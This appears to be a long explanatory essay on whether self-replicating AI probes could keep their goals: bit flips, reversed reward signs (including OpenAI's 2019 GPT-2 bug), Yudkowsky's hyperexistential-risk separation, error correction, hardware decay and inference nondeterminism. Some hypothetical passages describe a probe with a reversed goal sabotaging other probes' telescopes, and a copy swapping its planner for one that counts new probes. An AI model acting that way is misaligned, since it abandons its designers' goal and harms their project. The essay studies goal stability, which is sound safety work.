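Random bit flips in a neural network will usually break it. Whatever its goal, a copy relies on its weights to recognise what it sees, make plans and remember them. Random flips are very unlikely to turn a copy built for mapping into one that pursues only growth, because they would have to change the weights that give it its aim and leave its abilities intact. An attacker who could choose which bits to flip could do far more damage with far fewer flips.

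The classifier that kept outputting "bird" had a fault that looked like a preference, but it would have taken no steps to find a bird. A probe with a similar fault might report a planet in every direction, which would make its survey useless but would not be value drift.

But nobody knows how a future AI's network would store its goals. If training concentrated them in a small number of weights, a few bit flips in those weights could matter much more than these averages suggest.

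An AI might also hold its goal in one place, as an explicit formula. Suppose a copy scores each plan by adding 1 point for every planet mapped and 0.01 points for every new probe built, then carries out the plan with the highest score. If the top exponent bit of the 0.01 flips, each new probe is worth about 3 × 10³⁶ points, far more than the copy could ever earn by mapping planets. Its telescopes, factories and planning still work, but they now serve a coherent new goal, which is to build as many probes as possible.

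Smaller errors in a formula can matter too. Suppose the copy counts only objects at least 1,000 km across. Flipping one bit in the exponent can lower that limit to about 4 km, and the copy might then spend centuries cataloguing asteroids. Flipping a different bit could raise the limit so high that no planet qualifies.

At the Earth rate, any particular bit has only about a 1 in 365,000 chance of flipping during the 500-year voyage. But if 10¹¹ copies made such a voyage without error correction, that bit would flip in about 270,000 of them. A formula is short, though, so a probe could store many duplicates of it and compare them.

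### When the sign of a reward was reversed

The sign bit is the most worrying one in such a formula. If the score for a mapped planet changes from 1 to −1, the copy will prefer plans that leave the fewest planets mapped, and it will be as good at finding them as it was at finding plans that mapped the most.

Something similar happened in 2019, though the cause was a programming mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training GPT-2, an early language model, with a reward based on people's ratings of its text. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers noted that this would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from ordinary language, and the model remained fluent. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text,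 so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training ended.

A flip in a finished system is different from the reversed reward in training, which guided one update after another. Each update changed many weights together in whatever direction earned more reward, and this search for bad text made the result so coherent. A particle that hits a finished network changes one weight once, and no search follows. The finished network usually doesn't contain the reward either, since only the training process needs it.

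Some probes would be more exposed. If a copy keeps training itself during the voyage, a flipped sign in its reward could have the same effect as OpenAI's bug, with no one there to catch it. A copy that chooses its plans with an explicit formula would also be more exposed, because its planner uses that formula to search for a plan every time it makes a decision. In either case, the error has to last long enough to have an effect. A copy that learns slowly might notice its values reversing and stop itself while it still held most of the old ones.

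### Keeping the worst outcome out of reach

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes a way of designing AI with such errors in mind. He defines "hyperexistential risk" as the risk of an outcome worse than everyone's quick death, such as an AI that keeps people alive in order to torment them. An AI that contains an exact description, *V*, of everything people value also has what it needs to work out the worst possible world, the one where *V* is lowest, and a single reversed sign would make it pursue that world. Yudkowsky wants designers to keep their designs so far from any AI with such a goal that no small error could produce one.

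He doesn't ask for the same distance from ordinary disasters. He thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a small error away from one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. Engineers can only try to prevent those errors. Outcomes worse than death are a much smaller target, so a designer can hope to keep well away from them.

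Designers could try adding a decoy, a second term *W* that ranks something harmless as the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If the sign of the whole goal flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. But he expects the AI to see that nobody would write the code if it weren't in *W*, and so to leave *W* out of its successor's goals. A self-replicating probe builds a successor in every generation, so it would have many chances to drop the decoy.

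Yudkowsky considers making the decoy an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that the AI has a reason to keep *W*. The designers would then have to make *W* weak enough that the AI didn't devote all its effort to preventing that event. The decoy would still fail if the error reversed only *V*, because the AI would go on avoiding the decoy and would pursue the worst world.

People discussing the problem online credit the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a neater idea. Let *U* score each outcome between 0 and 1, and let *X* be something trivial that the AI can set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. The AI tries to maximize *X* × *U*, so it sets *X* to 1 and brings about the best outcome it can. If an error makes it minimize *X* × *U* instead, it sets *X* to −1 and brings about the same outcome. This wouldn't help if the error reversed only part of *U*, such as the part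 about suffering.

Yudkowsky proposes building early AI without the dangerous information, a full description of human values. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any effects its operators hadn't approved. A probe that only maps planets is close to this design, because the worst outcome under its goal is that no planets are mapped. If the goal's sign were reversed, the probe might sabotage other probes' telescopes, but it would have no reason to make anyone suffer.

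One reader at Arbital objected that such an AI wouldn't care whether it caused a catastrophe that killed everyone or one that was worse than death, even if it had to choose between them. Another doubted that an AI could learn what people value without also learning what they hate, because valuing a life without pain means comparing it with a life in pain. Yudkowsky suggests a partial way around this second problem, which is to label death and everything worse than death as "bad" in the AI's training examples, without distinguishing between them. But an AI trained on those labels would still have the indifference that the first reader objected to.

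## Can the program and its machinery be copied exactly over thousands of generations?

Each generation of probes has to copy both the file that holds the AI and the machinery that runs the AI and builds the next probe. Engineers already know how to copy a file almost perfectly, as often as they like. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, so any estimate of how accurate its copies would be after many generations is theoretical.

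### How long does a lineage have to be?

Filling the galaxy takes about 10¹¹ copies under any plan, but the number of generations depends on the plan. Repeated doubling would take only 37 generations if distance didn't matter. If each probe travelled only 5 light-years to the next star, a lineage that crossed the galaxy's full width of about 100,000 light-years would have about 20,000 generations.

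The originator could also send probes directly to distant targets instead of spreading by short hops. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point out that a probe coasts for most of its flight, so reaching a more distant target takes longer but requires few extra resources. They imagine a civilisation that takes the planet Mercury apart, turns it into solar collectors and uses the power to launch probes at millions of other galaxies. Each probe that arrives then launches more at the stars around it. By their count, two or three generations would reach nearly every star.

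Within a single galaxy, only one generation of probes would be needed if all of them were launched directly from home. At Drake's figure of 10²² joules per launch, 10¹¹ launches would take 10³³ joules, about a month of the Sun's output.

The length of a lineage is therefore a design choice, and it affects how far a mistake can spread. Suppose one copying in a million introduces a mistake that nobody corrects. Filling the galaxy then produces about 100,000 mistakes under any plan. With direct launches, each mistake affects one probe, so about 100,000 probes are faulty. In a lineage of 20,000 generations, every copy made after a mistake inherits it, so the last copy has a 2% chance of carrying at least one. If most probes were at the end of lineages that long, about 2 billion would be faulty.

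A probe launched directly across the galaxy, however, takes a million years to cross it at a tenth of the speed of light, and its files have to last the whole way on the same hardware. A chain of short hops takes longer because the probes have to stop and build copies, but each generation gets new hardware and another chance to check its files.

### Copying without fading

A photocopy of a photocopy is blurrier than the original because each round adds new smudges to the old ones. Digital copying avoids this. If a memory cell has lost a little of the charge that stands for a 1, the computer still reads it as a 1 and writes it back at full strength, so small errors disappear instead of adding up.

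Wiley offers ordinary computer memory as evidence of how well repeated copying works. The charge in each memory cell leaks away, so the chip has to keep reading and rewriting every bit. At a typical rate of 16 times a second, it rewrites each bit 20,000 times in about 20 minutes.

Rewriting doesn't help once a bit has flipped completely, because the computer then preserves the wrong value. The simplest remedy is to store each bit three times and use the majority value. If each duplicate has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has only about a 0.03% chance of being wrong (3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³).

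A checksum detects errors but can't repair them. A 256-bit checksum has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a randomly corrupted file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of having the same checksum as the original. Even if all 10¹¹ copies were corrupted, the chance that any of them would pass is about 1 in 10⁶⁶. A parent that finds a mismatch can copy the file again before it launches the probe.

Error-correcting codes can repair a file using far less storage than keeping three copies. In a simple code, each extra bit records whether a group of data bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The groups overlap, so if one bit flips, the combination of groups that no longer match their records shows which bit it was. More elaborate codes can correct many errors at once. A good code that doubles the length of a file can recover all of it after half of the pieces are lost, or after a quarter are corrupted,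 even if it isn't known which ones.

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how little redundancy a code can get away with. If each stored bit has a probability *p* of flipping, it can carry at most 1 − *H*(*p*) bits of the original data, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Below this limit, there are codes that make the chance of an error as small as the designer likes by using longer blocks of data, without increasing the share of extra bits. At the error rate for memory on Earth, about one bit in 365,000 would flip during the previous section's 500-year voyage. *H*(*p*) is then about 0.00005, so the extra storage could in theory be as little as 0.005% of the file. Practical codes need more, but far less than storing three copies.

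### A petabyte for a billion years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that digital error correction could preserve an AI's values for millions or even billions of years with almost no chance of an error. In an online discussion of the claim, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) intact for a billion years.

Another participant estimated an answer using plain majority voting, assuming that bits flip at the rate on Earth, 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, and that the computer resets every group of duplicates to its majority value once a day.

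With only one copy of each bit, the file is lost, because each bit flips about 5.5 times on average and only 0.4% never flip.

With three copies, a group goes wrong only if two of its bits flip on the same day. The daily chance of that is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²². Over 3.65 × 10¹¹ days and 8 × 10¹⁵ groups, that adds up to about two million errors.

With five copies, three copies of the same bit have to flip on the same day to cause an error, which has a chance of 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³. The whole petabyte then has about a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error.

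Voting within one computer does not protect data from an earthquake or a careless deletion, so the estimate also assumes that the data is stored at five sites. Each site is assumed to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its data on any given day, and the other sites replace lost data within a day. The data would be lost for good only if all five sites failed on the same day, and the chance that this never happens in a billion years is about 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

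The reader wondered whether a civilisation that gave up 24/25 of its storage to backups would lose out to less careful rivals. The reply was that only a few crucial files, such as the minds that make its decisions, would need this much protection. For a probe, the added weight could be tiny. An AI with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that DNA can store about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. At that density, 25 copies of the AI would weigh less than a millionth of a gram.

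An originator has many copies to protect, not just one file. Take 10¹¹ copies of this AI, each running for 100,000 years with the same daily vote. The expected number of uncorrected errors in the entire galaxy is:

| Duplicates of each bit | At the rate on Earth | At the rate in geostationary orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 billion | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 2 | 60 million |
| 7 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| 9 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

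Even at the higher rate in orbit, nine duplicates of each bit would make a single error anywhere in the galaxy very unlikely. With five duplicates, voting every hour instead of every day would cut errors by a factor of 576, because three of the five would have to flip within the same hour to cause one.

### When the checker can fail

These estimates assume that the computer always counts the votes correctly. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) examines what happens when every part can make mistakes, including the parts that count the votes.

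He began with a memory that nobody corrects. If it has a probability *ε* of flipping in each cycle, then after *s* cycles its chance of being right is

½ + ½(1 − 2*ε*)ˢ

This falls towards one half, at which point the memory is no better than a coin toss.

He then considered a part that takes three inputs and outputs the majority. If each input is independently wrong with probability *η*, and the part itself malfunctions with probability *ε*, the output is wrong with probability

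*η*′ = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

The outputs of such parts can be fed into repeated rounds of voting. If each part malfunctions less than one time in six, the error rate settles at a level where voting removes errors as fast as the parts create them. For parts that malfunction 8% of the time, that level is roughly 10%. If parts malfunction more than one time in six, every round of voting brings the result closer to a coin toss.

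An error rate of 10% would be too high in practice, and a machine with a single output wire can't be more reliable than the last part that handles the signal. Von Neumann solved this by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires. The signal counts as a yes if at least 93% of the wires are on, and as a no if at most 7% are on. After each operation, the wires pass through a scrambler and another round of voting, which pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off.

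Von Neumann's method of carrying each signal on a bundle of wires works if each part malfunctions in fewer than about 1.07% of its operations. For parts that fail 0.5% of the time, he calculated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction in 2.7% of operations, a bundle of 10,000 in about 1 in 6 billion, and a bundle of 20,000 in about 3 in 10¹⁹. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann thought this was impractical with the technology of his day, but modern transistors fail far less than 0.5% of the time, so a probe would need far less redundancy.

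Gács (1986) studied reliable computation under similar conditions and concluded that information stored anywhere in such a computer decays, and so it "must be actively maintained". This could be a problem for a probe that crosses the galaxy in a single flight. Armstrong and Sandberg expect their probes to be inert on the way, which would rule out a daily vote. Over a million years at the rate on Earth, about 0.5% of a probe's bits would flip, which a good error-correcting code could repair on arrival. At the rate in geostationary orbit, each bit would flip 1.7 times on average and have only about a 52% chance of being right at the end. A probe exposed to that much radiation would have to turn on occasionally during the flight to correct its memory.

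### Is the chance of a mutation zero?

By Shannon's theorem, an error-correcting code can make the chance of an error as small as anyone likes, but not zero. Some people debating the problem online claim that error correction reduces the chance of a mutation to exactly zero. The difference hardly matters when the chance is 1 in 10⁶⁶, but figures like that cover only the errors that the code fails to correct. A real probe is much more likely to go wrong in some way the calculation leaves out.

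After the computer compares two checksums, it has to store the result, "match" or "no match", somewhere. If a single unprotected bit holds the result for one second, the chance that it flips in that time is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the rate of bit flips on Earth. That is some 10⁶¹ times greater than the chance that a corrupted file would have a matching checksum.

The voting estimates also assume that errors are independent. With five duplicates, the calculated chance that a group fails on a given day is about 3 × 10⁻³². But if one particle strike in a trillion corrupted three of the duplicates at once, groups would fail about 2 billion times as often. The originator would therefore want to keep the duplicates on separate chips, preferably in different parts of the ship.

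Von Neumann called his own assumption of a constant failure rate unrealistic, because the rate might vary from part to part and change with age or past use. He also warned about loops, in which a faulty signal returns to the part it came from. Without the scrambling step, loops can produce a machine that "remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them".

Similarly, a checker with a hidden defect could write the same wrong value to all five of a probe's duplicates, which would then agree from that point on. Two checkers of different designs could catch each other's faults if the probe had some way to settle their disagreements.

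Error correction cannot fix a fault in the original file. If the original software has a bug that only shows up after 10,000 years, every copy inherits the bug and still passes its checksum. More accurate copying makes it more certain that every probe in the galaxy has the same bug.

Forethought also acknowledges that an AI has to keep learning to pursue its goals, and that this learning might change its values even if the stored original stays intact.

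### Copying errors in living things

Evolution removes harmful copying errors, or mutations, mostly because the organisms that carry them leave fewer offspring. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that this works only up to a certain error rate.

Consider a molecule made of a sequence of *L* symbols, each with a probability *u* of being miscopied. A copy has a chance of (1 − *u*)ᴸ of being perfect. If the original sequence reproduces *σ* times as fast as its mutants, it can hold its own only if *σ*(1 − *u*)ᴸ is greater than 1, which means roughly

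*L* < ln *σ* / *u*

With an error rate of 1% per symbol and a tenfold reproductive advantage, selection can preserve a sequence of at most about 230 symbols. In a longer sequence, errors build up faster than selection removes them, and the original disappears even though it reproduces fastest. Biologists call this an error catastrophe.

Obermayer and Frey (2009), in *Escalation of error catastrophe for enzymatic self-replicators*, describe a puzzle about the origin of life. A replicating molecule has to be long enough to function, but its error rate may be too high to preserve a sequence of that length. They found that the problem gets worse when the molecules depend on enzymes among them to help one another replicate. As errors reduce the share of working enzymes, even the fittest molecules replicate more slowly, so the group tolerates fewer errors than the simpler theory predicts.

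A probe has a much longer sequence to preserve. If *L* is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits and accurate copies have a tenfold advantage, the error rate would have to stay below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per bit in each generation. At the error rate on Earth, a 500-year voyage without error correction would exceed that limit by a factor of about 20 million. Error correction would bring the rate far below the limit.

If a changed goal doesn't slow reproduction, as with a change to von Neumann's component D, the original has no advantage over the mutant, so in the formula *σ* is 1 and ln *σ* is 0. Selection alone would then not preserve the original goal at any error rate above zero, and the goal's survival would depend entirely on error correction.

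### Decay without a changed bit

Copying a probe's files perfectly might not be enough to keep its lineage going. Kowald (2015) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that the lineage's machinery could deteriorate "without a single bit being changed" in the ships' computers. Machines cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy, so the parts of a new probe differ slightly from the blueprint. Those parts then build the next probe, and the deviations can grow from one generation to the next.

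Kowald describes a probe's condition with a single number, *S*, which starts at 1 and falls by the same proportion in each generation:

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ

He sets *q* at 0.95, so each probe works 5% less well than its parent. A worse probe also needs longer to build a successor. The time in years is

*T*(*n*) = 425 / (*S*(*n*) − 0.1)

The first generation takes 500 years, and the time per generation grows without limit as *S* approaches 0.1, where replication stops. The lineage reaches that point after about 45 generations. Kowald assumes the stars are 5 light-years apart, so the last probes are 225 light-years from home. At that spacing, the volume they have explored contains roughly 400,000 stars, a tiny fraction of those in the galaxy.

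The expansion slows long before it stops. In Kowald's model, ships travel at 1% of the speed of light and cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000. By his formula, the 44th generation alone would need about 90,000 years to replicate.

Kowald offers this as a reason we see no alien probes. The galaxy could contain many civilisations, each surrounded by a small sphere of worn-out machines that will never reach us.

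The size of the sphere depends heavily on *q*:

| Function kept in each generation (*q*) | Generations until replication stops | Distance in hops of 5 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 225 light-years |
| 99% | 230 | 1,150 light-years |
| 99.9% | 2,300 | 11,500 light-years |
| 99.99% | 23,000 | 115,000 light-years |

If each generation lost only one part in 10,000, the lineage could cross the galaxy before it failed. Longer hops would also help, because they would require fewer generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan requires only two or three, and even at 95% fidelity the lineage would last 45. But a probe on a longer flight would have more time to wear out.

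### Does quality have to fall in every generation?

Kowald's formula leads to collapse for any *q* below 1, because the probes never recover lost function. He admits that real systems can do better, and gives living cells as an example. Cells make their proteins with ribosomes, which are partly made of protein, so a faulty ribosome can produce faulty parts for the next ribosomes. Biologists once worried that these errors would multiply until the cell died. Mathematical models from the 1970s showed that this happens only if the ribosomes' accuracy is below a critical level. Above that level, where living cells normally operate, the error rate stabilizes.

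A simple calculation shows how the same could be true of probes. Let *x* be the share of function that a probe has lost, *b* the new loss that occurs when it builds a successor, and *a* the fraction of its own loss that it passes on. The successor's loss is then

*x*′ = *b* + *ax*

In Kowald's model, each probe passes on 95% of its own loss of function (*a*) and adds 5% of new loss (*b*), so in the long run all function is lost. If a probe passed on only half of its own loss, with the same 5% of new loss each time, the total loss would level off at 10% and replication could go on indefinitely. The result therefore depends on whether a worn machine has to build an equally worn successor.

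Ellery thinks a lineage could avoid the catastrophe. He says error-correcting codes and limits on the number of generations would preserve the probe's instructions, but Kowald's machines decay even when the instructions are perfect. His more relevant suggestion is that precision measurement and calibration could maintain manufacturing quality over the generations. He cites a history of precision engineering in support, but doesn't model the idea.

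The history of machine tools is a good reason to doubt that quality must fall with every generation. People built the first accurate machine tools with less accurate ones, and later generations became more accurate still. For example, a workshop can make surfaces flatter than any it already has by grinding three rough metal plates against one another in alternating pairs. Two plates can fit together while one is hollow and the other bulges, but all three pairs can fit only if every plate is flat.

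A probe could also check its instruments against nature. Atoms of a given element emit light of the same wavelengths at every star, so each generation could measure its own standard of length instead of copying its parent's. The probe could then compare every part with the dimensions in its blueprint and melt down any that were too far off. This would work like a checksum for hardware, except that a part always differs slightly from its blueprint, so the probe has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

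Kowald agrees that designers could avoid the catastrophe, but thinks they would have no reason to. Quality control takes time, and the machines that do it must also be built. He assumes that the designers live for a few thousand years at most and care mainly about results from nearby stars, which they might live to see, so they would choose a fast, less accurate probe whose lineage eventually fails.

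This argument doesn't apply to an originator that wants every planet in the galaxy mapped and can wait for the results. A lineage that fails after 225 light-years would miss almost all of those planets, so better quality control would be worth some delay. An originator racing a rival might still accept weaker quality control to save time.

Ellery also notes that self-replicating probes keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail. If each probe builds ten successors and eight of them fail, the number of working probes still doubles every generation. This growth makes up for random failures as long as the survivors are no worse than their parents, but if all ten successors are slightly worse, the lineage still declines.

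Kowald calls his model a toy, and his 5% loss is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the real loss until somebody builds a factory that copies itself. A probe's factory would also have to work with whatever ores it found at each star and make everything from rocket engines to computer chips.

### Would worn machinery change a copy's goals?

In Kowald's model, wear ends the lineage without changing its goals. He assumes that probes "will never change their minds or question their mission". A copy with blunt tools and a blurred telescope has broken down, but its values have not drifted. Wear would also stop a lineage that had drifted for some other reason, because a probe whose only goal is to grow needs working factories as much as one built for mapping does.

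A worn factory could affect a copy's goals indirectly, by making memory that loses bits more often. With five duplicates of each bit, a tenfold increase in the rate of flips produces a thousandfold increase in uncorrected errors. The galaxy-wide estimate based on the flip rate on Earth would rise from 2 errors to 2,000. Most of them would not affect a copy's goals, but a few might. A parent could reduce the risk by testing each new computer before loading the AI, or by storing more duplicates.

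Worn measuring instruments could cause a subtler problem. Suppose the copies are meant to map every object at least 1,000 km across, and each generation makes its ruler 1% shorter than its parent's. After 45 generations, a copy's "kilometre" is only about 640 metres long, so it maps objects as small as 640 km across. A checksum would not detect this error, because the number in the copy's file is still 1,000.

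If the copy's goal is about real kilometres, the copy has made a mistake and will correct its list once it has a good ruler. But if the goal is about whatever its own ruler reads as 1,000 km, the copy is now trying to map different things, even though its file is unchanged. The originator could guard against this by defining the kilometre as a fixed number of wavelengths of light from a particular atom, which every copy could measure for itself.

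## Would identical copies given identical inputs behave identically?

If an originator copies its files onto a second computer without error, the two computers will behave identically as long as they start in the same state, run a deterministic program and receive the same inputs in the same order. Computer scientists rely on this principle to keep backup computers synchronized. However, present-day AI systems often aren't deterministic, and probes at different stars would be unlikely to receive the same inputs in the same order.

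### How replicas stay in step

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, describes a machine with a set of possible states, a set of commands, and a rule *e* that gives the next state:

*s*′ = *e*(*c*, *s*)

If two machines in state *s* both carry out command *c*, they both end up in state *s*′. Their states still match, so the next command also takes them to the same state, and this continues as long as they receive the same commands.

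Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) explains how to build a reliable service from several computers, called replicas, that run the same program. Every working replica must receive every request (Agreement) and process the requests in the same order (Order). If up to *t* replicas might give wrong answers, 2*t* + 1 replicas are enough, because the correct ones will always be in the majority. A probe could carry three such computers, and if a cosmic ray corrupted one, the other two would outvote it.

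Identical copies can diverge just because one runs faster than the other. Schneider gives the example of a program that repeatedly reads a sensor and adjusts a piece of machinery. Two computers running this program at different speeds would read the sensor at different moments, so they could get different readings and make different adjustments. His solution is to have a separate program read the sensor and send each reading to the replicas as a request. Anything that reaches a probe's AI from outside, even the time on its clock, would have to be sent to every copy in the same way.

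The copies' starting states must also match completely, and a probe that knows its own serial number already differs from the other copies. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes simulated conversations among language models that always chose their most likely next word. The conversations still diverged from run to run, which the researchers attribute to the names and identifiers that each run gave its agents.

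### Random choices

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities.

Random sampling need not stop two copies from matching. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the random numbers normally come from a generator, a formula that produces a fixed sequence from a given starting point. If the originator copies the generator's state along with everything else, and the rest of the computation repeats exactly, both systems will pick the same tokens. This would not work for a probe that drew its random numbers from physical noise.

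Users can also remove the randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always pick the token with the highest score. Even then, the same question often gets different answers.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on which numbers they add first. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

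- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1: the first two make 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027: the first two make 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

A neural network adds thousands of numbers to produce each score, and a graphics chip divides this work among many small processors, called cores. One common theory was that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the chip adds their results in a different order each time.

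Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that this theory is mostly wrong. In its example, a graphics chip repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gets exactly the same result every time. The problem arises because servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. Each core can do whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but this would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the chip may split each sum across several cores and then combine the parts. That changes the order of the additions, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

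### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 answers diverged from one another later.

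The researchers then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a batch that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same fix into SGLang, another widely used program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the system generates tokens with the usual fast arithmetic and then checks them against a slower, repeatable calculation.

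### Different chips

Even with a fixed batch size, copies can behave differently if they run on different hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on two types of graphics chip, using two or four chips at a time and three batch sizes. On one set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these twelve setups. When they used 32-bit arithmetic instead of bfloat16, the variation on those problems disappeared, but small differences remained on some other tests.

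Changing the number format can change a model's output even when the hardware stays the same. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared bfloat16 with float16 on identical hardware and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts led to different outputs, depending on the model and the test.

Probes would be prone to this problem because each generation builds its own computers and might have to adapt the design to local materials. But the originator could specify the number format, the rounding rule and the order of every addition as part of the program. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a version of this for models that run on varying numbers of chips. The originator could also use whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in memory. Either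 method might make the AI slower, but that would probably be acceptable for a probe with centuries to spare.

### How one token changes what an AI does

Most rounding errors are too small to change what a model writes. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a small error in the scores changes its choice only when the top two scores are almost equal.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's token choices when it handled one text at a time and when it handled 32 together. Of 32,640 choices, 62 (0.19%) changed. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were closest. At a rate of 0.19%, if each choice were independent, a 1,000-token answer would have about an 85% chance of containing at least one change.

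They also trained models to choose more decisively. In a test on school mathematics problems, the share of answers that differed between the two batch sizes fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

A model chooses each token based on the text before it, so once one token differs, two answers can keep diverging. An AI agent, which uses a model to take actions, may then run a different command, get a different result and base its next decision on that. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents to fix software bugs, half of them at temperature zero. Pairs of attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. At temperature zero, one model solved about 35% of the tasks on an average attempt but about 60% at least once in five attempts, so success on many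 tasks depended on which path the agent happened to take.

In one case, two agents trying to change a feature of Django, a tool for building websites, produced matching text for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent guessed the right file and searched only there, but it put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and succeeded.

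Small differences don't always grow. *MemCode* (2026) reports a test in which an AI system with a long-term memory answered the same 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero. The best and worst totals were only 13 questions apart, although individual answers can change without changing the total much.

Whether a difference grows depends partly on what the system is doing. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found that a tiny change to a model's input either disappears in the first few layers or grows rapidly. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that run in a feedback loop. The researchers repeated each run from the same starting point, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations. Of the 192 chaotic runs, 190 separated from their repeats by more than 1%, while 182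 of the 192 runs that had settled into a repeating cycle stayed within 1% of theirs for all 1,500 steps.

In a chaotic system, more precise arithmetic can only delay the divergence between two copies. If a difference doubles at every step, an error in the seventh digit reaches 1% after about 17 steps, and an error in the sixteenth digit reaches 1% after about 47. The copies would have to repeat each calculation exactly to stay identical indefinitely.

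### When does a difference affect the goal?

Both Django agents were trying to make the same change, and the one that failed broke down without acquiring a new goal. Two probes could also diverge while keeping the same goal. For example, a near-tie might lead one copy to survey a system's inner planets first and its duplicate to start with the outer planets. Ten years later, they would have different memories but the same finished map.

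But the two routes might lead to different decisions. Suppose the copy that starts with the outer planets runs short of power and considers replacing its planning program with one that uses less power but measures success by the number of new probes instead of mapped planets. The other copy always has enough power, so it never considers the replacement. If the first copy makes the replacement, its values will have drifted as an eventual result of a rounding error that affected where it pointed its telescope.

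The second copy would have done the same thing in the same situation. Both copies had the weakness from the start, and the rounding error only determined which one encountered the situation that exposed it. Perfect determinism wouldn't have removed the weakness. It would only have ensured that, given identical inputs, either both copies replaced their planning programs or neither did.

A rounding error in the last digit could also directly change the decision about the planning program, but only if the copy rated the two programs almost equally. A designer can therefore reduce the risk by giving the copy such a strong preference for its original goal that decisions about the goal are never close. This offers less protection against indirect effects, because a close choice between two harmless words can still lead to a very different situation later.

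In all of these experiments, the researchers set the tasks and compared the outputs. They did not test whether an AI's goals had changed, so their results show that behaviour can diverge, but not how often this would lead to value drift.

### Lockstep between the stars

Two probes at different stars observe different things. To have identical inputs, they would each have to send the other everything they observed and process the combined observations in the same order.

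The originator and its copies can't process events in the order they hear about them. Suppose the originator sees a solar flare in the same year that a copy 4.2 light-years away discovers a moon. The originator learns about the flare first and the copy learns about the moon first, so they need to agree on a single order. *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* describes a way to do this. Each event gets a numbered timestamp, and every computer processes events in timestamp order, using a fixed rule to break ties. In a later note on the paper, Lamport says that his understanding of special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two distant events came first, helped him see how to deal with the problem.

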